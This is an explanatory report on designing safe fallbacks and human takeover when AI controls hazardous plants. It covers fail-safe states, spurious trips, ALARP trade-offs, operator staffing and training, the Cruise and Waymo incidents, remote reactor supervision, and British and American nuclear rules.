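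The term "fail-safe" describes an arrangement of equipment better than it describes a piece of software such as an AI. IEC 61508 leaves the concept out. CENELEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2001), the European edition of the standard, explains that the concept may be valuable when a system is fairly simple and its ways of failing are well defined, but most AI meets neither condition. A supplier can still fairly claim that the heater fails safe whatever the AI does, because that claim is about the switch.

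Flight is the standard example of an activity with no quick safe state. An aircraft cannot stop in flight, and a twin-engine airliner over an ocean may be three hours from an airport. Until it lands, it is safe only under continuous control, which is a case IEC's note allows for. Critical flight controls therefore have several channels, so that if one fails, the others keep working.

Automatic landing systems are either fail-operational or fail-passive. If a fail-operational system loses one part close to the ground, the rest completes the landing. When a fail-passive system fails, it leaves the aircraft steady and in trim, and the pilot has to land it or climb away. Fail-passive equipment is simpler, but it relies on the pilot being ready to take over. When the autopilot on Air France flight 447 disconnected, the aircraft was in level flight, but the pilots still lost control.

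An AI may perform a fail-operational function only if something else can continue the work. For cooling, this could be a conventional controller with its own instruments. Designers must also ask how long the reserve has to last. If a reserve controller fails on average once in 10,000 hours, it has a 0.03% chance of failing during a three-hour flight diversion and a 7% chance of failing during 30 days of reactor cooling. People have more time to react to each fault in the reactor than in the aircraft, but the reactor needs either a second reserve or staff who can repair the first.

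If there is no reserve and no safe state within reach, it is sensible to refuse the activity before it starts. An aircraft with a failed flight computer can stay at the gate, and a plant can postpone moving a hazardous load until the backup crane controller is working.

### The harm a needless trip can do

Even if a safe state is always available, sending the plant there at the slightest doubt can add risk. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC call it "a key safety principle" not to stress a reactor's protection systems unduly, as the turbine trips in their maintenance example would. The IAEA glossary lists a turbine trip as an example of an event that designers expect at least once in a plant's life. A reactor can cope with these trips, but the cooling has to start and work each time.

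IEC classes a false trip as a "safe failure" because the safety equipment can still act. The term can hide that the resulting shutdown may not be safe for the plant.

Suppose engineers connect the hourly monitor described earlier to a reactor's trip. Over 14 months, the AI develops one fault on average. The monitor catches 95% of such faults and raises about 10 false alarms in that time. Assume that one trip in 100,000 leads to fuel damage because the cooling fails afterwards, and that one AI fault in 10,000 leads to fuel damage if nobody responds to the monitor, because other protection nearly always prevents the damage. These are round numbers for illustration, not those of a real reactor.

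Without the connection, the risk of fuel damage over the 14 months is 1 in 10,000. With it, the 11 trips contribute a risk of 1.1 in 10,000 and the missed faults add a little more, so the connection raises the total risk by about 15%. If the monitor's false-alarm rate were ten times lower, the connection would cut the original risk by about three-quarters.

Adelard sees a similar trade-off when an AI provides the early warning. It might correct faults before they stress other protection, but extra spurious trips could cancel the benefit. A dutyholder should therefore set a maximum spurious trip rate before connecting any AI or monitor to the shutdown system. The note in IADC Lexicon recommends basing that limit on the extra risk that a trip creates elsewhere.

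### Expected harm and ALARP

The reactor calculation is an example of a simple rule, which is to choose the option with the lower expected harm. Let p be the probability that carrying on will cause an accident, H the harm it would do, and S the expected harm from stopping. The plant should stop if

p × H > S

This rule ignores the money and effort that a stop costs. If the dutyholder simply adds the cost, C, to the right-hand side, it gives the same weight to a pound of lost production as to a pound's worth of harm. ALARP does not allow that. If d is the factor at which a cost becomes grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove, the plant should stop unless

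C > d × (p × H − S)

The law gives no fixed value for d, so any number is a judgement. Suppose an accident in a chemical plant would do harm valued at £10 million, and there is a 1% chance that carrying on will cause it. The expected harm is £100,000. Stopping carries risks worth £20,000 and loses £300,000 of production. An even-handed comparison favours carrying on, since the total cost of stopping, £320,000, exceeds the £100,000 of expected harm. Stopping reduces the expected harm by a net £80,000. With d set at 10, the dutyholder would have to accept up to ten times that, or £800,000, in lost production, so it should stop.

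The extra weight applies to cost, not to the risk of stopping. If that risk were valued at £120,000, stopping would make people less safe, and ALARP would give no reason to stop.

ALARP also requires the dutyholder to look for better precautions, whereas the expected-harm rule only compares the options someone has listed. A limiter that keeps some cooling water flowing might reduce the chance of an accident from 1% to 0.1% and waste £5,000 of water. The remaining expected harm would be £10,000, less than the risk of stopping, so the plant could keep running while someone investigated.

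Nobody should do this arithmetic during an emergency. The estimates are too uncertain, and an operator under pressure to keep producing may choose the ones that favour carrying on. The dutyholder should do it when designing the trip, then let the trip operate at its setting.

### When the safe manoeuvre does the harm

A collision in San Francisco shows that the move to a safe state can itself injure someone. On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over while she was trapped underneath, and dragged her about 6 metres. She survived with serious injuries.

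The car pulled over to reach what the industry calls a minimal risk condition. Pulling over is usually a good choice, because a car that stops in a traffic lane may be hit from behind or block an ambulance. Engineers hired for Cruise's inquiry found that the car had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. Its software was designed to pull over after that kind of side impact, but to stay put after the kind of collision that had happened. In November 2023 Cruise recalled 950 cars to change the software's response.

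The car chose its safe state using the same model of its surroundings that had just proved wrong. An independent trip avoids this weakness in a plant, but a car cannot avoid it as easily. It needs to perceive the road to pull over, and no simple sensor like a thermostat can detect whether someone is underneath it. Staying still requires much less information, so after a collision that the car has not fully interpreted, stopping until a person has looked is a better default than driving on, even at walking pace.

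Stopping is not always right either, since a car that halts on a railway crossing has to move. Designers therefore need to compare the harm each default could do when it is the wrong choice, and pick the one whose worst case is more tolerable. They also need to analyse the hazards of moving to the safe state, not just those of the state itself. If a crane carrying radioactive waste hits something unexpected, its parking position may be the safest place for the load, but the crane should stay still until someone has checked what it hit.

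### Reduced power and fixed settings

A plant can sometimes move to a state between normal operation and a full stop. IEC recognises that a process may pass through several intermediate safe states before reaching the final one. In Adelard's 2021 study for ONR, one suggested response to a degraded machine-learning system is to reduce performance while people plan the recovery. Intermediate states can avoid a needless trip and give people more time.

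Halving the slow plant's heater power, for example, doubles the time to its limit from nearly six hours to nearly twelve. The fast plant gains less. If equipment cuts its power when the liquid is already 3 °C above normal and there is still no cooling, the time left depends on how deep the cut is:

| Fast plant's heater power | Time from 3 °C to the 10 °C limit |
|---|---|
| Full power | 59 seconds |
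| Half | Just under 2 minutes |
| One-tenth | About 10 minutes |
| One-hundredth | About 98 minutes |

Only the last cut gives a crew that typically needs 40 minutes a reasonable chance of acting in time, and by then the plant is producing almost nothing, so a full trip would be simpler. Reducing power is more useful when some cooling remains, because the plant may then be able to run at the lower level indefinitely.

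Reducing power does not make every plant safer. The Chernobyl reactor was unstable at low power, and the 1986 accident happened during a test in that condition. Engineers therefore have to analyse an intermediate state, such as reduced power, as thoroughly as any other.

Another option is for equipment to lock controls at fixed settings when the AI becomes suspect. If the AI normally holds the slow plant's valve at about 60% open, the equipment could lock it there, but this works only while conditions stay the same. If warmer cooling water removed a quarter less heat, the valve would need to be 80% open, and leaving it at 60% would bring the liquid to its limit in about 23 hours. Locking it at 80% would cover both cases, though it would overcool the liquid on ordinary days. The fixed setting should therefore be based on the worst conditions in the operational envelope, not on the AI's last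 or average output.

An intermediate state also needs a time limit, or it may become the normal way to run the plant. Nuclear operating rules typically allow a set time to repair broken equipment, and operators must shut down the reactor if the repair isn't finished by then. In the slow plant, a locked valve might be acceptable for eight hours, with someone reading both thermometers every hour. If nobody has restored proper control by then, or if someone misses a reading, a timer that does not depend on the AI should switch off the heater.

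## What must the organisation provide so that people can take over?

A fallback such as the locked cooling valve works only if someone is there to read both thermometers every hour, knows how to restore proper control, and is allowed to switch off the heater without asking a manager. The dutyholder has to arrange this before the AI goes into service.

### Dividing the work between people and the AI

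Allocation of function means deciding which tasks people do and which machines do. The traditional way is to compare their strengths. In 1951, the American psychologist Paul Fitts and colleagues listed machines as better at fast, repetitive work and people as better at improvising and using judgement. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC still accept relative strengths as a criterion. They add that giving a function to a machine also gives someone the task of supervising it, which is particularly important for AI because its faults are hard to identify reliably.

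In the slow cooling plant, the new tasks might be:

| Task the AI takes over | Tasks this creates for people |
|---|---|
| Adjusting the cooling valve | Watching the valve position and temperature, and staying able to set the valve by hand |
| Estimating the liquid's temperature from its sensors | Comparing the two thermometers |
| Recommending when to service the pump | Reviewing the recommendation and inspecting the pump |
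| Any of these | Checking, after a change to the AI or the plant, that earlier test results still apply |

A dutyholder that overlooks these tasks will overestimate how many staff it can do without. Suppose four operators each spend three hours of a 12-hour shift adjusting valves. An AI that does this work seems to save 12 hours, or one post. But if each operator then spends ten minutes an hour checking the AI, the checks take two of those three hours, and the total saving is four hours, or a third of a post.

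People must also be able to do the tasks they are given. Since attention fades during long monitoring, "compare the thermometers on the hour" is a more realistic instruction than "watch the AI". Bye argues that designers often consider the human role last, and that if the plant will depend on human oversight, that role must be part of the system from the first day. By the time the equipment is installed, it may be too late to add a second thermometer or a handwheel on the valve.

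The three regulators suggest that the dutyholder could give some functions back to people if monitoring shows the AI is affecting the plant's safety culture. The dutyholder can do this only if it still employs people who can perform those functions.

### Training and practice

ONR's sandbox participants discussed operators' need to know the basics of how an AI works, what it is for, how it fails and where its limits are. It helps an operator in the slow plant to know which thermometer the AI uses, that nobody has tested it with less than 60 tonnes in the tank, and that its output can look normal when it is wrong. The operator doesn't need to know the mathematics of neural networks.

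CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC add that training may need to cover how to identify AI failures, as well as how to take control and give it back. In some exercises on identifying failures, the AI should be right and an instrument wrong, or crews will learn to take over every time. In some exercises on restoring the AI, the readings should return to normal before anyone has found the cause, so that the right decision is to leave the AI off.

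ONR names handovers in urgent situations as one of the difficulties of human oversight, along with fatigue and keeping people attentive. It is better to start a handover exercise without warning near the end of a night shift, with one person away from the control room, because an exercise that starts at nine in the morning with a full crew expecting it tests none of these difficulties.

Instructors may soon be able to stage more of these exercises. Halldale Group's *AI Comes to Nuclear Plant Operator Simulators* reports that the AI company Nuclearn and the simulator maker GSE Solutions announced a partnership in October 2026. Instructors will be able to use Nuclearn's AI to write simulator scenarios in ordinary language. Nuclearn also plans to offer AI support for operators' decisions. If one supplier's AI both advises the crew and writes their exercises, the exercises may leave out the failures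 that its developers overlooked. Instructors should therefore write some exercises themselves, based on real incidents.

Real failures are too rare to keep people in practice. With the hourly monitor described earlier, each of five crews would receive a genuine handover request about once in six years. The dutyholder therefore has to schedule practice in manual control. If each crew in the slow plant controlled the valve manually for two hours a month, the AI would be out of use for ten hours in about 730, or 1.4%. Crews can do this on the real plant when it is steady, but they need a simulator to practise handling faults. The dutyholder can find a suitable interval between sessions by testing crews at different times after their last practice.

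ONR reports that regulators and industry agreed safety cases must consider how reliance on AI affects staff skills in the near and long term. This matters most where people make the final decision on the AI's output or must step in if the AI becomes unavailable.

A company can also lose the capacity to take over even if its remaining staff stay skilled. Suppose ten radiographers each read 20 weld films a day, and the company keeps only two of them after it introduces AI. A sample then shows that the AI has been missing defects, and 2,000 films need rereading. The original ten could have finished in ten working days, but the remaining two would need 50 and would have no time for new welds.

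For jobs that AI supports, the three regulators advise dutyholders to consider keeping a minimum level of qualification and enough people to cover for one another. The minimum qualification should be based on the job people must do when the AI has failed. The American Nuclear Society's *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation* argues that new reactors need training suited to supervisory rather than manual control. That is reasonable for a reactor whose safety never depends on manual control, but if a safety case relies on an operator setting a valve by hand, the operator must practise setting it.

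### One operator and ten units

Suppose one operator supervises ten units from a central control room. Each unit asks for help once per 100 hours on average, and each request takes 20 minutes. If the requests are independent, the chance that a unit asks while the operator is busy with one of the other nine is

9 × (20 minutes ÷ 100 hours) = 9 × 0.33% = 3%

A unit that has to wait usually waits about ten minutes. The operator is busy with requests only about 3.3% of the time, so a manager might think one person could supervise 30 units.

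But a shared cause, such as a storm or a faulty software update, could make all ten units need the operator at once. If the operator handles them one at a time, at 20 minutes each, the last would wait three hours. With 30 units, the last would wait nearly ten hours.

This problem is easy to miss in average figures. The ten units make about 876 independent requests a year. About 26 of these have to wait, for a total of about 4.4 hours. A single event that affects all ten units adds 15 hours of waiting, more than three times the yearly total for independent requests.

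How many operators the plant needs for such an event depends on how long each unit can wait. For ten simultaneous requests of 20 minutes each, using times from the cooling plants:

| Time available at each unit | Operators needed |
|---|---|
| 298 minutes (slow plant, early sign) | 1 |
| 88 minutes (slow plant, late alarm) | 3 |
| 20 minutes (slow plant, tank drained to 20 tonnes) | 10, with no time to spare |
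| 54 seconds (fast plant) | No number is enough |

These are minimum numbers, because some requests will take longer than 20 minutes. The operators should start with the unit that has the least time left, not the one whose request came first.

Ten people with almost nothing to do on a normal day would be expensive, and they would probably find it hard to stay alert. It is usually more practical to make sure every unit can reach a safe stable state and wait there. If each unit had the slow plant's 15-minute timer, a lone operator would take over one unit and the other nine would switch off their heaters. The dutyholder would lose production, but nobody would need to hurry.

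### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power failure put out traffic lights across San Francisco, where Waymo runs driverless taxis. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that they have made the safest choice. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day and sent so many requests that a backlog formed. The delayed answers added to the congestion. Waymo paused the service and directed the cars to pull over and park.

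Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when it first deployed the cars, and said afterwards that it was adapting them to its present scale. The requests had worked during smaller power cuts. A precaution that depends on people can therefore stop working as a fleet grows, even if the precaution stays the same.

Waymo (2026) reported that about 70 remote workers were on duty worldwide in February for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials cited company data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes during the power cut. If 70 people had been on duty that day and had all worked on San Francisco, each would have had about 23 stoppages to handle.

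The overload built gradually. A Waymo director told a city hearing that the cars coped fairly well early in the power cut, and The Voice of San Francisco reports that requests increased as the cars met more dark junctions during the evening. A dutyholder in a similar position could monitor the queue and stop sending out units when it passes a set length, before the people answering are overwhelmed.

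Waymo was also slow to answer its emergency telephone line for first responders. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that one of the city's emergency dispatchers spent 53 minutes on hold. According to SFCTA (2026), the county transport agency, Waymo said the surge in requests had also delayed answers on this line. The line was meant to help when a car was in the way, but the event that stalled the cars also overloaded the line. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times.

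The ten-unit calculation assumes that each request takes the same time regardless of the others. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) points out that some of the stalled cars were blocking other Waymo cars, so workers might have needed to move particular ones first. Requests could therefore take longer to handle when the queue was longest.

Waymo has since given its cars more information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. It also told the hearing that it had improved its staffing for major incidents, but would not say how many people it had added. Reducing unnecessary requests is a good remedy because it shortens the queue, but power cuts are only one shared cause of requests. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Waymo paused its service in the city again in November 2026 after several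 cars could not get through flooded streets.

Outsiders cannot check whether companies with self-driving vehicles have enough remote workers. Seven of these companies answered questions from a US senator, but none disclosed how often remote workers step in, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Outsiders need that figure to calculate how often requests for help will overlap.

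### Small reactors supervised from a distance

Some developers of small reactors plan to supervise several sites from one centre. The NRC's *Proposed Part 57*, a draft US rule for microreactors, would permit remote and autonomous operation. Power Magazine reports that it could allow one licensed operator to oversee a whole fleet.

*Characterizing the Human Factors of Offsite Monitoring and Remote Operation*, by Green, Morrow and colleagues from the NRC and Idaho National Laboratory, compares possible arrangements for operating reactors remotely. In one, a remote centre controls the reactors, but each site has a full control room with staff who can take over. In another, the sites have no control room. They might have a small panel for shutting the reactor down, and staff might travel there only when needed.

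Green and colleagues note that research on remote air traffic control and shipping found significant workload problems when operators handled several locations at once. An operator running several reactors might also confuse one with another. *Operational Challenges in Small Modular Reactors* adds that staff could work on the wrong unit, or make the same error on several identical units. If a remote centre hands a reactor to its local control room, small differences between the two rooms' screens, in colours or terms, could mislead the people taking over. Both teams also need a reliable way to verify who has control.

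Remote reactors have one advantage over driverless taxis in that designers can make a small reactor that needs no human action for a long time after shutdown. But a severe storm could cut power and data links at several sites and block the roads to them. If staff normally reach a site in two hours but might need a day in a storm, the reactor's safe state should last well over a day without them. Designers should assume that every site in the region will need a visit at once.

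### Permission to stop

A trained operator with enough time may still hesitate to shut down the plant, because the cost of a shutdown is immediate and obvious while the accident it might prevent is not. When the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in the North Sea in 1988, two neighbouring platforms kept pumping oil for a time into the pipelines they shared with it, which fed the fire. The disaster killed 167 people, and Lord Cullen's public inquiry criticised the managers of those two platforms for not shutting down sooner.

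Handover requests from an AI make this pressure worse. With the hourly monitor, about 10 in 11 requests are false alarms. If managers treat every needless shutdown as a mistake, an operator who shuts down at every request will be blamed about 10 times for each time they are right.

Ignoring the requests would rarely have visible consequences. In the earlier reactor example, one AI fault in 10,000 leads to fuel damage if nobody responds. An operator on one of the five crews would receive about five genuine requests in a 30-year career. If they ignored all five, the chance of fuel damage would be about one in 2,000, which is far too high for a reactor. Yet nearly every operator who did this would retire believing they had been right.

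The dutyholder therefore has to change what happens to people who stop the plant. It can state in writing that any qualified operator may shut down on their own authority, and that managers will judge the decision by what the operator knew at the time. Restarting should need more approval than stopping. In its accounts, the dutyholder should charge a needless shutdown to the AI or its monitor, not to the shift's production figures. Above all, managers must follow these rules after an expensive false alarm, because staff will remember what managers did better than any written policy.

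Shutting down at every doubt would cause needless trips, which have their own risks, so operators also need smaller steps that they can take freely, such as taking the valve out of the AI's control or reducing power. If manual control lowers output, the production target has to allow for it. Otherwise, crews will be reluctant to use manual control and will give control back to the AI too early.

Production targets can also undermine a takeover long before anything fails. A dutyholder may introduce AI to cut staff, then use it to run the plant closer to its limits. Each change may look reasonable on its own, but together they leave fewer people with less time to act. The same review should therefore cover both staffing and safety margins.

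### Who is to blame when a takeover fails?

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that people near an automated system may become a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the nearest operator absorbs the blame for a failure they had little power to control, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, where much of the public discussion was about the pilots' mistakes.

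Under nuclear regulation, legal accountability already rests with the dutyholder. ONR accepts that the dutyholder may pass some governance work to its suppliers, but the dutyholder cannot avoid accountability by blaming the operator or the company that built the AI.

This is a strong answer to whom a regulator should pursue, but it does not fully answer Elish, because an employer can accept legal accountability and still discipline the operator. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC also acknowledge that once a machine makes decisions, a person may or may not be responsible for its behaviour, and that this could profoundly affect how regulators license reactor operators.

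In 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber hit and killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was looking at a phone. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, but the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The driver could have watched the road, but federal investigators also criticised Uber's oversight of its drivers. The company had earlier reduced the crew in each car from two people to one, leaving that person alone with a long monitoring task of the kind that people do badly.

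Fair investigators would ask whether the operator had a recognisable sign of the problem, enough time, working controls, suitable training and permission to act. If any of these was missing, the main fault lies with whoever designed or staffed the arrangement. Investigators could also put other trained crews through the same events on a simulator without telling them what is coming. If many of them fail too, replacing one operator will not fix the problem. This test depends on records of what the AI displayed and when, so the dutyholder should keep those records on equipment that neither the operator nor the supplier can alter.

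### Understanding an AI that someone else built

A dutyholder that is accountable for a bought-in AI has to understand it. This is known in British nuclear regulation as being an intelligent customer. ONR expects dutyholders to develop their own ability to assess AI products, understand how they fail and judge whether they meet the plant's needs. It acknowledges that the nuclear sector currently has few people with these skills. Someone also has to work out what a wrong output would do to the plant, which takes more than knowledge of AI.

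Suppliers may resist sharing the necessary information. ONR warns of intellectual property disputes when a dutyholder asks for evidence about an AI component or its training data. The dutyholder should settle this before signing the contract, while it can still choose another product. For the slow plant, the contract might require the supplier to disclose the conditions it tested and the errors it found, and to report failures at other customers' plants. If the supplier refuses, the dutyholder can still use the AI where the plant tolerates any output, but it has little basis for relying on a handover because it cannot tell its operators which failures to expect.

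The dutyholder also needs to control changes to the AI. ONR notes that an update may alter the AI's behaviour enough to invalidate earlier safety evidence, and calls for secure, traceable update procedures. An update can also invalidate the operators' training. If operators have learned that the AI opens a valve slowly, they may mistake a new version's faster opening for a fault.

Updates are especially risky where one operator supervises many units. If a supplier installs a faulty version on ten units overnight, all ten may need the operator the next morning. The dutyholder can reduce this risk by updating one unit, watching it for several weeks and then updating the others a few at a time. A fault that appears soon after installation would then affect only one or two units, which one operator could handle. A fault that appears only in rare conditions could still affect all ten at once,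 so each unit must be able to stay in a safe state until the operator can attend to it.

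## What do regulators require today?

Nuclear law already requires dutyholders to control changes such as AI updates and to employ enough trained operators, but very little of it mentions AI. Most of what regulators have published about AI is guidance or discussion. Dutyholders therefore have to work out what general safety law requires of a handover and know which texts an inspector can enforce.

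### Which texts are binding?

A dutyholder may have to deal with four kinds of text:

- **Laws and licence conditions** bind the dutyholder, and the authorities can prosecute it or stop its work if it breaks them.
- **A regulator's guidance** explains how inspectors will judge a safety case, or describes one acceptable way to comply. The dutyholder may choose another way if it can show that the result is as safe.
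- **Industry standards** are voluntary until a law, licence or contract requires them.
- **Discussion papers and research reports** have no legal force, even when a regulator publishes them.

The 2024 discussion paper by CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC lists questions about handover, but its disclaimer states that it represents neither requirements nor guidance. The three regulators add that if one of them accepts a use of AI, the others need not accept a similar one.

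They thought the nuclear industry was unlikely to have agreed standards for AI in the near future. Until it does, they suggested starting from existing standards and looking for gaps. In their example, a company wants to use AI in a control room to help reactor operators make decisions. No standard covers this use of AI, but existing standards cover control rooms, software and the classification of safety functions. The company would apply those as far as they fit, then find another way to manage the risks they don't cover.

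In the slow cooling plant, a control room standard could cover the alarm that signals the operator to take over. A software standard would fit the AI badly, because it would require a complete specification to test against. The dutyholder could compensate by adding a conventional temperature trip, which existing standards fully cover.

### Britain's goal-setting law

British safety law is largely goal-setting, which means that it fixes the result and leaves the dutyholder to choose how to achieve it. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect people so far as is reasonably practicable, which is the duty behind ALARP. Under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965, nobody may operate a nuclear installation without a licence, and ONR attaches 36 standard conditions to each site licence. At least five of them affect a handover from AI:

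| Licence condition | What it requires | What this means for AI |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Only suitably qualified and experienced people do work that may affect safety | The person who takes over must be competent to do the AI's job |
| 22 | The dutyholder controls modifications to the plant | Someone must assess the AI, and later updates to it, before installation |
| 23 | An adequate safety case identifies the limits and conditions needed for safety | The operational envelope becomes an enforceable limit if safety depends on it |
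| 27 | Suitable and sufficient safety mechanisms are connected and working | The plant may not run with its trip disconnected because the AI seems reliable |
| 36 | The dutyholder has enough staff and controls changes to its organisation | It must assess the effect on safety before the AI replaces any operators |

None of these conditions requires that a person be able to take over from an AI, or sets a time limit for doing so. A dutyholder could comply by using a trip with no handover, provided the trip reduced the risk far enough. This flexibility suits the fast plant, where requiring human control would make things worse.

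ONR (2024) confirmed in a policy paper that it applies the same principles to AI as to any other technology. The paper responded to ministers, who had asked how regulators were following the government's five general principles for AI, which include transparency and accountability. It creates no new duties.

Under the policy, how much a dutyholder must be able to explain depends on the AI's role. If conventional equipment working alongside the AI can control the risk, the dutyholder only has to show that the AI's failure could not harm safety or security. It has to explain much more if the AI performs a critical function itself. In April 2024, no civil nuclear site in Britain was using AI to perform a critical safety or security function. ONR worried that companies might avoid useful AI because they wrongly assumed the regulator would refuse it.

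Under the policy, an operator who thinks a handover arrangement is unsafe can also report it to ONR, and whistleblowing law protects workers who do so. This could help where managers are reluctant to hear that the crew cannot take over in time.

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) regulates chemical works and most other hazardous plants in Britain. It enforces the same 1974 Act and expects employers to assess the risks, including cyberattack, of any use of AI that affects health and safety. Regulations from 2015 also require sites with large quantities of dangerous substances to take all measures necessary to prevent major accidents. These rules do not prescribe a handover either.

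### Britain's revised principles

ONR's inspectors judge safety cases against its Safety Assessment Principles. The current edition dates from 2014, and ONR made minor corrections to it in January 2020. ONR's *Safety assessment principles consultation 2026* (2026) gives December 2026 as the target for publishing a replacement, and inspectors will use the current edition until then.

Most of the draft is guidance, and ONR tells inspectors to look for an overall balance of safety instead of applying each principle rigidly. Even so, ONR's draft is the most detailed British text on when a safety case may rely on people. It ranks safety measures in order of preference:

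1. passive measures, such as a concrete shield
2. equipment that starts automatically
3. equipment that a person has to start
4. administrative measures, such as a rule or procedure

Handover usually ranks third or fourth. This does not rule it out, because a lower-ranked measure can still add to defence in depth. But a dutyholder that relies on an operator to reopen a cooling valve should expect an inspector to ask why equipment could not do it.

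A safety case may rely on a human action only if people have enough time, adequate information to diagnose the fault, suitable procedures and training. The dutyholder should record each such action as a claim, classify it by its importance to safety, and show that the crew can manage the workload. For the slow plant, the claim would have to name a specific action, such as taking the valve out of the AI's control and opening it after the temperature alarm, and state what it contributes to cooling.

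The draft includes the 30-minute principle on time and guidance for designers to consider how quickly things go wrong. Ideally, a failure should make the plant safer or have no significant effect. If it makes the plant less safe, conditions should change slowly. The slow plant nearly meets this second principle, but the fast plant clearly does not.

The dutyholder should show that its safety measures can bring the plant to a "stable, safe state" after any fault the design has to withstand. It should also work out how long the equipment must keep running, including the time needed to bring in a replacement. Operators should have direct confirmation that a safety system has acted fully and correctly, and its alarms should not reset themselves. An AI could not then clear an alarm just because the readings looked normal again.

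ONR would probably class an AI that controls a plant within its normal range as a safety-related system, which does an operational job but also benefits safety. Faults in such a system should not cause too many demands on the safety systems. An inspector could therefore question an AI that trips a reactor every few weeks, even if the reactor shuts down safely each time.

According to ONR (2026), the revision replaces the term "computer-based safety systems" with "programmable safety systems" because programmable chips can cause the same problems as software. It also shortens the text considerably and merges many specialised principles into broader ones, which are easier to apply to new technology but leave more for the inspector and the dutyholder to argue about.

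One part of the draft deals with AI by name and says that a dutyholder that uses AI to write parts of a safety case should check that the results are fit for purpose and tell readers where AI had a substantial influence. ONR used AI, with human oversight, to help draft the revised principles.

### United States: who may touch the controls

American rules are more prescriptive. Under section 50.54 of the NRC's regulations, only a licensed operator may manipulate a reactor's controls, meaning the equipment that directly affects its power or chain reaction. A licensed operator must be at the controls whenever the reactor is running, and must know about and consent to any use of other equipment that could affect the reactor's power.

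An AI cannot hold an operator's licence. The NRC's rules do not ban automation itself, since reactors have used automatic controllers under them for decades. It is less clear how the rules apply to an AI that chooses its own sequence of actions, because the AI would be making decisions that the NRC licenses people to make. On a cautious reading, the operator must at least know what the AI is about to do and be able to stop it.

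The regulations also require a site with one operating reactor to have at least two senior operators and two other licensed operators on each shift, with one of the senior operators in the control room. In an emergency, the crew may depart from the plant's licence conditions if people need immediate protection and no action within the licence would clearly provide it, but a licensed senior operator must approve. This approval requirement is a strong reason to keep a qualified person in charge of an AI, which should never leave its limits without human approval.

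The NRC's general design criteria, which set minimum requirements for water-cooled power reactors, include the rules on safe states. The protection system must start automatically and must fail into a safe state, or another acceptable one, if it loses power or becomes disconnected. It must also be separate enough from the control systems to keep working when one of them fails. An AI controller could not share a vital component with the protection system unless the protection that remained after that component failed was still adequate.

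### The American gap assessment

In June 2023, the NRC began checking whether its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides could accommodate AI. Each guide describes an acceptable way to meet the regulations. The NRC published the results in October 2024 and describes the framework as "generally sufficient", with some areas where more guidance might help.

The Southwest Research Institute did the analysis, and Nuclear Engineering International describes its method. For each guide, the researchers asked whether someone could use AI within its scope, whether it was flexible enough to allow AI, and whether it gave reviewers adequate guidance for evaluating AI. They found potential gaps in 71 guides, roughly one in seven, and sorted the gaps into eight categories.

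Three of these categories concern the work of people in the plant:

- **Implied manual actions:** some guides assume that an operator or technician will do a task that an AI could do instead.
- **Periodic testing, monitoring and reporting:** guides make the same assumption about routine checks. This category contains the most guides.
- **Training and human factors:** operators' jobs may change, and it is unclear whether their training should cover only the controls they still use, or whether AI systems should have switches for handing control to operators in special circumstances.

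Both open questions in the last category have fairly clear answers where the safety case relies on a handover. The AI needs a switch, and training has to cover the controls the AI normally uses. An AI whose every possible output is safe may need neither.

Most of the regulations require an action without specifying that a person must do it. This helps developers, but the rules may not help in deciding who should take over. In two areas, emergency core cooling and the toughness of reactor metal, the regulations require physics-based models, so a model that only learns from data would not comply.

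If a safety system contains AI, the researchers would also expect tests before plant startup to cover software malfunctions and the fail-safe design. They wanted designers to provide ways to identify unfamiliar inputs and abnormal outputs, and to stop errors from spreading. Monitors still miss many of these inputs and outputs, so a plant could follow this advice and still need an independent trip.

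The 71 potential gaps don't contradict "generally sufficient", because a regulation may allow an AI while the guide gives reviewers no good way to decide whether it is safe. The institute suggested that the NRC write new guides on problems common to many uses instead of adding a sentence about AI to dozens of old ones. Handover would be a good subject for one of the new guides.

### Smaller crews for new reactors

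The fixed crew sizes suit large reactors whose safety may depend on quick, skilled work by several people. Developers of small reactors want fewer staff. In 2021, the NRC accepted a plan by the American company NuScale for three licensed operators to run up to 12 reactor modules from one control room.

In October 2024, the NRC proposed Part 53, a more general set of rules for advanced reactors. The applicant would propose a crew and justify it with an analysis of the work people have to do, instead of following a table. If a reactor could meet its safety requirements without human action, its operators could work under a general licence, so the NRC would not license each one individually. The company would train and qualify them to NRC standards.

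Basing crew size on the crew's tasks is sensible, but an AI can change those tasks after the NRC has approved the crew. The NRC could require a new staffing analysis before any such change.

### Why the NRC now writes "super intelligence"

The NRC's website now uses "super intelligence" (SI) in place of "AI", and the two terms refer to the same technologies unless a page states otherwise. NRC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that an executive order of 29 September 2026 introduced the term and that the agency is updating its communications to match.

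The NRC's pages on "superintelligence" (SI) cover fairly ordinary software, such as programs that classify event reports. Elsewhere, the term usually means a machine far more capable than people. The change of name from "AI" does not create a stricter class of system or a new duty for operators. Searches for American rules need both terms, because older documents keep their titles and some pages still use "AI".

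### Canada and the IAEA

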